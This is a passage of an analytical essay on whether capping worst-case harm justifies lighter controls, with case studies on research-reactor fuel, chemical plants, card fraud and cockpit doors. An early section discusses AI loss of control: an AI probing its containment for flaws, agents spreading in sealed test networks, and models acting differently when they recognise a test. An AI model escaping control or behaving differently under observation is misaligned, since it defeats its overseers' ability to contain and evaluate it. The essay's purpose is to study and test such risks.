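Open models trail the best closed models by four months, which is a large gap in ability but leaves little time for repairs. AISI estimated in May that the length of the software tasks that leading AI systems can reliably complete doubles every 4.2 months. If that pace holds, an open model can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model can.

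Suppose a new closed model can find flaws in the software of hospitals and power grids, its developer gives defenders access on the first day, and a comparable open model appears four months later. A hospital that installs repairs within a month finishes three months before the open model appears. A power company that needs two years to replace its control system is exposed for 20 months after the open model appears. Restricting the closed model for longer would not help the power company once the open one was available.

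The estimate is an average across many abilities, so open models may catch up faster in hacking or more slowly in biology. Some attackers will not wait, because they can steal a model or trick a closed one into helping them. But a developer can lengthen the period by letting defenders use a model before its public release.

### Is there any ceiling on loss of control?

Many researchers doubt that the damage from an AI system much more capable than people can be dependably limited. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that such a system would kill everyone if built with anything like present methods. A capable AI system could look for flaws in the networks, alarms and switches meant to contain it, whereas a virus cannot study air filters and redesign itself in response. If the AI system succeeded, nobody would be left in a position to investigate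 the failure and improve the defences.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) concentrates on less extreme possibilities. Jackson expects accidents with AI to become a normal part of life, costing from millions to billions of dollars. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that some accidents are inevitable in complicated systems whose parts affect one another quickly, because nobody can foresee every way that small failures will combine. AI agents make such systems faster and more complicated. Jackson concludes that countries should prepare to withstand and recover from these accidents, and that the countries that prepare may eventually benefit more from AI than those that adopted it sooner.

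His argument gives a good reason to build defences against AI accidents, but he does not claim it rules out the extreme cases. A more direct reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that an AI system needs computers, electricity and access to do anything, and people control all of these. Kapoor and Narayanan, for example, expect people to keep AI under control through ordinary engineering and oversight. If no single system has access to much, even a clever one may be unable to do much harm.

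This reply is convincing for present systems with narrow permissions. It gets weaker as companies connect AI to more of their work, because the connections that make an agent useful also increase the damage it can do. Jackson cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five firms already using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The reply also assumes that the software enforcing the permissions has no flaw the AI system could find. As long as nobody can show this, the case for prevention is much stronger for the most capable AI systems than for air filters or bank accounts.

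### What makes ceilings fail

Defences against different dangers can share a weakness. Air cleaners, vaccine factories and data centres all need electricity, and hospitals need working computers to identify infected patients. A computer attack during an epidemic could therefore increase the maximum harm the disease could do. Foresight Institute recommends defences made of many independent parts that monitor one another, so that if one goes wrong or is corrupted, the others can stop it. But the institute's version needs sensors that monitor dangerous technology almost everywhere, and it admits that people should be aghast at so much surveillance.

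Unlike an accident, an attacker can also search for the weakest point. Suppose a city has 1,000 public buildings and good filters in 990 of them. A natural virus that arrives in a random building has a 1 per cent chance of meeting no filter, but an attacker who finds the list of unprotected buildings can choose one every time. For the same reason, a defence that stops 99 per cent of past attacks may stop none of those that somebody designs after studying it.

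Protection may also encourage people to take more risk. Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that drivers responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which cancelled the expected saving in lives. Later research casts doubt on an effect that large. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that seat belts saved lives and found no clear sign that they made people drive less carefully.

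Near the epidemic threshold, however, even a small increase in risk-taking matters. If filters and masks hold R at 0.9, and people feel safe enough to increase their close contacts by 12 per cent, R rises to just above one and the limit on the outbreak's size disappears. Companies can make the same mistake when they buy good backups and then connect machines they used to keep apart, or when they trust a secure test environment enough to give an AI agent wider powers.

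### How to find out whether a ceiling is real

Anyone who claims to have limited the damage one offender can do should state the limit as a number before testing it. A bank might say that no single stolen login can cost it more than $5 million. It could then pay outside experts to try to exceed that figure in a copy of its systems, with a larger reward the further they get. The experts should be allowed to corrupt an update from a trusted supplier, because NotPetya got in that way. The bank should also switch off its main network and time how long it takes to resume work using only offline backups.

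Researchers could test air cleaners against disease by randomly assigning them to whole towns, because much more of the transmission would then happen inside the protected area. They would need machines strong enough to change the air many times an hour, monitors to confirm that the air was cleaner, and laboratory tests for infection rather than reports of symptoms. The trial would have to be large enough to detect a fall in infections of 10 or 20 per cent. Governments could also release harmless particles at several stations on the same day to measure how many people an attacker might expose. To test the promise of a vaccine within 100 days, they could give manufacturers the genome of an unfamiliar but mild virus without warning and record when the first doses were ready for trials.

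AI developers could put agents in a sealed imitation of the internet, switch off the safeguards that block hacking, and tell the agents to spread as far as possible. Testers would record how many machines the agents reached before the operators noticed and whether the off switch still worked. An AI system that recognises a test may behave differently, so some of the trials should look like ordinary work. Developers would have to repeat the trials for every new model, because a barrier that contained one system may not contain a more capable one.

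No test can show that failures are as rare as the earlier break-even example required, but testers can check what happens when several defences fail together. For example, a city could rehearse an epidemic in which its hospitals have no computers, its power supply is unreliable and a tenth of its air cleaners have stopped working without anyone noticing.

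## Do governments relax enforcement once the worst case is smaller?

Good defences take away a reason for surveillance but don't guarantee that officials will give it up. For example, a city that has filtered its air and stocked vaccines may no longer need to record everyone's conversations, yet its government could go on recording them.

No government has built anything like Bostrom's Panopticon and later taken it down. But governments and companies have reduced the harm that several smaller dangers can do, and then had to decide what to do with the old controls. If they act in line with the argument for limiting damage first, we would expect them to have loosened those controls. The evidence from research reactors, chemical plants, payment cards and airliners is mixed.

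### Nuclear fuel that needs less guarding

A bomb maker needs uranium rich in uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium is highly enriched if at least 20 per cent of it is this isotope. Terrorists who stole enough of it could try to build a bomb that would destroy a city centre. Below 20 per cent, a bomb is impractical unless the thieves enrich the uranium further, which takes an industrial plant.

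American rules for guarding nuclear material follow this difference. The NRC's *Safeguard Categories of SNM* sorts the material into three categories by how useful it would be for a bomb. Two kilograms of plutonium are enough for Category I, the most dangerous. For uranium, the category depends on the enrichment and the weight of uranium-235.

| Category | Enriched to 20 per cent or more | Enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent |
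|---|---|---|
| I | 5 kg or more of uranium-235 | Never |
| II | Between 1 kg and 5 kg | 10 kg or more |
| III | Smaller amounts | Less than 10 kg |

A university reactor with 4 kg of uranium-235 in fuel enriched to 70 per cent, which is less than 6 kg of uranium in total, is in Category II. If the university switches to fuel enriched to just under 20 per cent, the same 4 kg is spread through about 20 kg of uranium and the reactor drops to Category III. The worst theft before the switch would have given terrorists part of a bomb, but after it they would need an enrichment plant to use what they stole.

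Nuclear material in a lower category gets lighter protection. An international convention, reproduced by FindLaw, sets protection levels for material stored during international transport. Category III material must be kept in an area with controlled access. Category II also requires a physical barrier and constant watch by guards or sensors, and Category I adds background checks on everyone who enters. In the United States, the NRC's rules for one type of enrichment plant list seven physical security provisions for Category I, under *Formula quantities of strategic special nuclear material*, and three for Category III, under *Special nuclear material of low strategic significance*, though the number of provisions is a crude measure of protection.

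Elizabeth Reed of the NRC, in *Using a Graded Approach in the Oversight of Security*, describes how this applies to the 31 research reactors that the commission licenses. All are in Category II or III, about two-thirds in III. None has to be able to defeat the "design basis threat", the armed attack that the most sensitive sites must plan for. They have to make theft difficult and help the authorities find anything that goes missing. Most rely on campus police or the local force. A few stand beside football stadiums that draw close to 100,000 people, and fans hold parties within 100 metres of the reactors.

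The biggest drop in protection therefore comes between Categories I and II. American university reactors are already below it, so switching fuel moves them between two fairly light levels. Still, the rule works as the argument predicts. *Forwards Amend 32 to License R-28 & safety evaluation*, the NRC's catalogue entry for an earlier licence change, records that one reactor revised its security plan to the Category III level because it had switched to low-enriched fuel.

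The government pushed reactor owners to reduce the danger. In a 2009 notice about another reactor, the NRC found that public safety and national security required the owner to convert to less enriched fuel. The Department of Energy paid for research on the replacement fuels, according to Argonne National Laboratory. *Going from HEU to LEU* (Keller and Reese, 2009) describes the conversion of Oregon State University's reactor from 70 to 20 per cent enrichment in September 2008. Some reactors need a fuel that did not exist when the programme began. *Milestone for new LEU research reactor fuel* (World Nuclear News) reports on a uranium-molybdenum fuel meant for six of them.

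A reactor called "converted" may still have highly enriched fuel in its core or in storage, which limits how far the guards can relax. According to the National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016), American conversion programmes use the term as soon as the operator inserts the first low-enriched fuel assembly. The NRC's categories avoid this problem because they depend on the material a site holds.

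Conversion also does little about sabotage. A reactor produces dangerous radioactive waste whichever fuel it burns, so somebody who blew it open could still contaminate the area. The NRC bases its sabotage rule on a reactor's power instead of its fuel's enrichment. Reed explains that reactors of 2 megawatts or more must protect against sabotage. A large reactor that converts therefore keeps that duty, and the rules relax only for the kind of damage that conversion has made smaller.

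Governments can also tighten enforcement again. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked research reactors to improve background checks, communications and access control. It tailored the requests to each site, and low-power reactors had to address only theft because sabotage there would do little harm.

### Chemical plants that got rid of their chemicals

In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began regulating sites that held chemicals terrorists might release, steal or tamper with. Its Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) listed 322 chemicals, each with a threshold quantity above which a site had to report its holdings. DHS placed the sites it judged high-risk in four tiers, with Tier 1 the most dangerous, and their owners had to write a security plan, admit inspectors and have staff vetted.

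The Government Accountability Office's *Chemical Security* (2026) cites a Department of Homeland Security estimate that the effects of an attack could range from deaths at a chemical site to an impact matching that of a nuclear explosion. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a site that uses high-risk chemicals. Once an owner removed the chemicals from a site, they could no longer be released or stolen there.

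Suzanne Spaulding, an official at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), told Congress in her *Statement for the Record* (2012) that more than 1,800 sites had removed all their listed chemicals since the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards programme began, and that more than 900 others had cut their stocks enough to stop being high-risk. The programme then covered 4,425 sites. A year later, DHS's *Statement for the Record* (2013) put the number of sites that had eliminated, reduced or modified their holdings at more than 3,000. By June 2023 the number of covered sites had fallen to 3,242, according to *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Monthly Statistics*, from DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

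A site could save a good deal of money by leaving the programme. CISA's *Retrospective Analysis of the 2007 Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2020) estimates the average cost to a site over the first ten years.

| Status | Ten-year cost per site (2017 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 | $1,389,308 |
| Tier 2 | $1,198,443 |
| Tier 3 | $417,858 |
| Tier 4 | $422,328 |
| Not high-risk | $3,293 |

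If these averages are a fair guide, a Tier 4 site that got rid of its chemicals would save about $419,000, and a Tier 1 site that moved down to Tier 3 would save about $970,000. Moving from Tier 3 to Tier 4 would save nothing. More than half of the industry's total cost was site security officers' time, and only 7 per cent was equipment such as fences and cameras, so the relaxation mostly meant giving those officers other work.

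These figures are weaker evidence for the argument than they seem. Some of the 1,800 sites may never have been high-risk. CISA also lists the sale or closure of a site among the usual reasons for leaving, and chemicals removed from one site may end up at another. An owner who cuts his stock to just below the threshold escapes the rules, though his site remains almost as dangerous as before.

Counts of sites that changed tier are even harder to interpret, because DHS sometimes changed how it assigned tiers. Pharmaceutical Technology reports that DHS found anomalies in one of its risk models and moved many of the affected sites to lower tiers or out of the programme. EHS Daily Advisor counts 99 sites that left in a re-tiering. Such sites could leave without removing any chemicals. CISA acknowledges in *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Tiering Methodology* that a new method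 in 2017 changed more tiers. Spaulding's figure of 900 is the best available evidence, since it covers only sites that stopped being high-risk because they had reduced their stocks.

### When the chemical rules lapsed

The whole programme stopped on 28 July 2023 because Congress had let the programme's legal authority expire. More than three years later it had still not resumed, largely because one senator objected to renewing it, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*.

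Controls therefore ended at about 3,200 sites where the worst case had not become any smaller. Owners now decide for themselves how much security they need. According to HSToday, CISA estimated that the programme had improved security at high-risk sites by an average of nearly 60 per cent, through tens of thousands of measures that owners no longer have to keep.

The government also lost its means of checking that the safer sites stay safe, and without such checks a smaller worst case is not a good reason to relax controls. Under the old rules, an owner who acquired a listed chemical above the threshold had 60 days to report it. Four months after the lapse, CISA estimated that 200 more sites had acquired dangerous chemicals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Warns Congress on Chemical Industry Terror Attacks*. A site that emptied its tanks in 2010 could have refilled them since the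 lapse, and CISA could not require the owner to report it.

Staff vetting is the part of the programme that companies miss most. When the programme ended, CISA was checking about 500,000 people against the government's terrorist watchlist. GAO reports 13 matches over the programme's life, or roughly one for every 38,000 people. Vetting cost the government about $500,000 a year for about eight years, or some $300,000 per match. A match does not prove that someone was planning an attack, and DHS cited privacy among its reasons for rejecting GAO's proposal for voluntary vetting. But the companies' wish for vetting is consistent with the argument, because they still hold the chemicals and the argument is not that such sites can do without controls.

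Nobody knows how the lapse has affected security. CISA told GAO in 2026 that it had not assessed the effects, and CISA no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form auditors can use. CISA's active chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between September 2024 and September 2025. Even if there have been no attacks since 2023, that would prove little, because attacks on chemical plants were already rare before the lapse.

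Controls under CFATS loosened in two ways. Sites that reduced their stocks left under a rule that linked controls to danger, and then all the others left because Congress did not renew the programme. A researcher who saw only that inspections had declined could easily mistake the second for evidence for the argument. The same caution applies to other chemical rules, because an agency can loosen them to save companies money, whether or not an accident would do any less harm. *EPA takes heat over planned chemical safety rollback*, from E&E News, describes a proposal by the Environmental Protection Agency to undo large parts of its rules on accidental releases two years after introducing them.

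### Why card companies put up with fraud

A thief with a stolen bank card could spend everything the owner has. One protection is a legal limit on the customer's loss. Under American law, a credit card holder is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised spending. For a debit card, the limit is $50 if she reports the loss within two business days and up to $500 if she takes longer, though she can lose more if she ignores a bank statement for over 60 days.

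Like the cap on a nuclear operator's liability, this limit moves the loss without reducing it. Banks allocate much of the loss through *chargebacks*. When a customer disputes a payment, her bank can return her money and reclaim it from the shop's bank, which takes it from the shop. For an online purchase with no extra identity check, the shop usually bears the loss unless it can show that the customer made it. If a thief used a stolen card's chip in person, the customer's bank usually pays.

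Transaction limits reduce the damage a card thief can do. Under European Union rules, a customer can tap her card for up to €50 without entering a PIN. The bank must ask for the PIN again after either €150 of tapped spending or five taps, depending on which count it uses. A thief who finds the card can therefore take at most €150 or €250 by tapping, even if the account contains €10,000.

With the loss this small, the card industry can tolerate a steady rate of fraud. The Nilson Report, a trade publication, put worldwide losses in 2023 at about $33.8 billion, or roughly 6.6 cents for every $100 spent. Companies could reduce that by refusing more payments, but they would lose honest sales. If a $100 purchase has a 2 per cent chance of being fraudulent and an honest one earns the shop $10, a shop that accepts it loses an average of $2 to fraud and earns an average of $9.80 from honest sales.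 Shops and banks apply this reasoning, which is Becker's about the best number of offences, millions of times a day.

The European rules write part of this trade-off into law. A payment company normally has to confirm an online customer's identity in two ways, for example with a password and a code sent to her phone. Standards that the European Commission adopted in November 2017 let the company skip this for payments that look low-risk, if its fraud rate is low enough:

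- up to €100 if fraud is no more than 0.13 per cent of the value of its payments
- up to €250 if it is no more than 0.06 per cent
- up to €500 if it is no more than 0.01 per cent

A company whose fraud rate stays above the threshold for two quarters in a row loses the exemption. Of the rules in these four records, this one sets out most exactly how much harm the authorities will tolerate and what happens when harm exceeds that level.

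But customers gain no privacy from the exemption, though they are interrupted less often. To use it, the company must check each payment as it happens for unusual spending, signs of malicious software or an odd location. Visa said in 2019 that its software had examined all of the more than 127 billion payments on its network in the previous year, taking about a millisecond for each.

Banks have little reason to stop monitoring payments. Checking one more payment costs almost nothing, fraud detection software prevents losses that banks and shops would otherwise bear, and banks need many of the same records to detect money laundering. This suggests that limiting the harm one offender can do may not end monitoring. However, a fraud alert usually leads to a blocked card or a text message and seldom to an arrest, so the consequences of being watched are much milder than in the Panopticon.

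### The locked cockpit door

On 11 September 2001, hijackers seized four airliners and killed 2,977 people, most of whom were not on the planes. The hijackers could kill so many people because they reached the controls. The Federal Aviation Administration then gave airlines until April 2003 to fit cockpit doors that resist bullets and forced entry. A passenger who cannot get through the door may still kill people in the cabin, or destroy the aircraft if he has a bomb, but he cannot steer it into an office tower. In most cases, that reduces the worst outcome from thousands of deaths to the deaths of the few hundred people on board.

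The door was also cheap. In *A Risk and Cost-Benefit Assessment of United States Aviation Security Measures* (2008), Mark Stewart and John Mueller compared it with air marshals, armed officers who travel among the passengers. They assumed that all the new security measures together saved about 300 lives a year, and credited the doors with 50 of them and the marshals with five. The doors cost about $40 million a year, or $800,000 for each life saved, while the marshals cost about $900 million, or $180 million for each. Regulators commonly spend between $1 million and $10 million to save a life, which is more than the doors cost and far less than the marshals did.

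The shares are judgements, because nobody can count the hijackings that a door prevented. In *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (2013), Stewart and Mueller avoided some of this difficulty by asking how often terrorists would have to carry out an otherwise successful attack for each measure to pay for itself. A second barrier, which protects the cockpit while the door is open, would be worthwhile if there were one such attack every 200 years, while air marshals would be worthwhile only if there were more than two a year. The gap is so wide that even large errors in the assumptions would leave the barrier looking better than the marshals.

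Passenger screening mostly grew after 2003, although it would have become lighter if governments relaxed controls whenever the worst case shrank. American airports restricted liquids in 2006, after British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners with liquid explosives, and installed many more body scanners after a man tried to detonate a bomb in his underwear in 2009. This is consistent with a strict reading of the argument, because a locked cockpit door doesn't limit the damage from a bomb.

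Small blades are a fairer test because someone with a penknife can no longer take over a plane whose cockpit door is locked. In December 2005 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens American passengers, allowed small scissors back into the cabin. It mentioned the stronger doors and wanted its staff to concentrate on explosives. In March 2013 it announced plans to allow pocket knives with blades of up to 6 centimetres as well. Its head, John Pistole, argued that such a knife could not bring down an aircraft. Flight attendants, airlines and members of Congress protested, and the TSA abandoned the plan in June.

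The attendants had a good reason to object, since they work outside the cockpit door. Limiting the worst case protected people on the ground but left the cabin crew to face whatever violence remained. In July 2025, more than 20 years after the doors were installed, the TSA stopped making most passengers take off their shoes. The government gave better scanning equipment as a main reason.

### Germanwings 9525

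On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door and set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. The crew could normally open the door from outside with an emergency code, but a pilot inside could override the code, a feature meant to keep out a hijacker who had forced someone to reveal it. The captain called through the door and beat on it. The aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, and all 150 people on board died.

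The cockpit door was built to keep attackers out, but it protected Lubitz because he was already inside. It lowered the maximum damage a passenger could do while also making a pilot harder to stop. Lubitz crashed into a mountain, but a pilot in his position could have chosen a city, so the worst a pilot could do was still close to the 2001 attacks. Anyone claiming that a measure caps harm therefore has to specify which offenders it covers.

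European regulators responded with more prevention. Within days, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency recommended that two people be in the cockpit at all times, and later rules added psychological assessments for new pilots and random alcohol tests. In 2016 the agency let airlines drop the two-person rule if their own risk assessments supported it, and German airlines did so the following year. Critics of the rule argued that it created its own risks because the cockpit door was opened more often and more people were let in. Like the lapse of CFATS, this loosening was unrelated to the size of the worst case, since a pilot could still do as much damage as before.

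### When controls loosen

| | Did the rule link controls to damage? | Who bears the remaining loss? | Does the monitoring have other uses? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fuel | Yes, by type and quantity | The public near the reactor | Few | Guarding requirements fell with the category |
| Chemical plants | Yes, by type and quantity | Workers and neighbours | Few | Safer sites left, then the rules lapsed for all |
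| Payment cards | Partly, by amount and fraud rate | Mostly banks and shops | Many | Fewer interruptions, but software checks every payment |
| Airliners | No | Passengers and cabin crew | Some, such as finding bombs | Screening mostly grew |

Regulators relaxed controls most reliably where they had set a threshold in advance. When a university changed its reactor's fuel, the material moved to another category and lighter requirements applied, so nobody at the NRC had to argue for fewer guards at that particular university. Pistole had no such rule. He had to defend a choice that would have looked terrible after the first stabbing, while keeping the ban was only a minor annoyance to each of hundreds of millions of passengers.

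Whether enforcement is relaxed also depends on who bears the loss. Banks and shops pay for most card fraud and for the checks that prevent it, so they gain by balancing the two. Chemical plant owners pay for security but would bear only part of the harm from an attack, so they have a reason to cut security however great the danger. They reduced the danger first because the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) made that the only legal way to avoid paying for security. Politicians bear hardly any of the burden of airport queues but may lose office over an attack, so they have a reason to keep the screening that causes the queues.

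Governments tend to keep monitoring that has other uses, even after the worst case is smaller. Payment records are useful for many purposes, and an airport scanner that detects knives also detects bombs. But the guards at a research reactor do little except protect the reactor, so they have less to do once its fuel is useless for making a bomb.

Four cases are too few to establish any of this as a general rule, particularly since the explanations came from those same cases. But they do count against the prediction that a smaller worst case is enough to make governments loosen controls.

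### What the cases can say about much larger dangers

The worst outcomes in these records are a nuclear explosion in a city and a repeat of the September 2001 attacks. Both are terrible, but civilization would survive either. Officials could also recover from mistakes. A bank that relaxes its checks too far sees losses rise within weeks and can tighten the checks overnight. A government that relaxed too far against an engineered pandemic might not discover its mistake until the pandemic had begun.

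In the two cases where the rule worked best, inspectors can also check with simple instruments that the worst case is smaller. They can measure how enriched a fuel rod is and look inside a tank to see whether it is empty, and neither result depends on how the public behaves. How large an epidemic can get, however, depends on whether millions of people wear masks and on how an unknown virus spreads. A law could require surveillance to end once defences hold the reproduction number below one, but officials who wanted to keep their powers could always dispute the estimate.

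A system for watching everyone would also be more like card monitoring than reactor guards. Most of its cost would come at the start, and it would help the police fight ordinary crime, which is how Bostrom expects it to pay for itself. If card monitoring is a guide, such a system would probably outlast the danger that justified it. Narrow controls at points of access seem more likely to loosen when the danger shrinks, because they have few other uses.

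A legislature that grants preventive powers could try to copy the NRC by stating at the outset which measured improvement in defences would end those powers. An expiry date is simpler but works less well. CFATS had one, and when that date came, dangerous sites and safe ones lost their controls on the same day.

### What record would count against the argument

The argument is partly a claim about what is justified and partly a prediction about what governments will do, and bad behaviour by governments refutes only the prediction. Even if every state in history had kept its controls after the danger shrank, surveillance of a well-defended society would still be hard to justify, but people would have much less reason to expect defences to protect their freedom.

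To test the prediction fairly, researchers would have to choose cases before knowing whether enforcement relaxed. They could list dangers for which a physical change cut the worst case at least tenfold on a known date, and record the number of inspectors, searches and people monitored for ten years before and after. They would also need a comparison group of similar dangers whose worst case had not shrunk, because otherwise general deregulation would look like an effect of the smaller worst case.

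The prediction would be doubtful if controls stayed the same or grew in most areas where the worst case had shrunk. It would also be doubtful if controls loosened just as often where the worst case had not shrunk, because its size would then not explain the loosening. Passenger screening since 2003 is an example of the first pattern, at least for small knives, and the lapse of the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) is an example of the second.

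The claim that a smaller worst case justifies lighter controls would be weaker if regulators had lightened controls for that reason and offenders had then repeatedly done far more harm than the supposed limit allowed. The Germanwings crash comes close to this pattern, but officials had never relaxed their checks on pilots because of the cockpit door. They had not considered that a pilot could use the door to lock others out. The strongest evidence would come from checking how many reactors and chemical sites had a theft, a break-in or an unreported return of the dangerous material after moving to a lower category.
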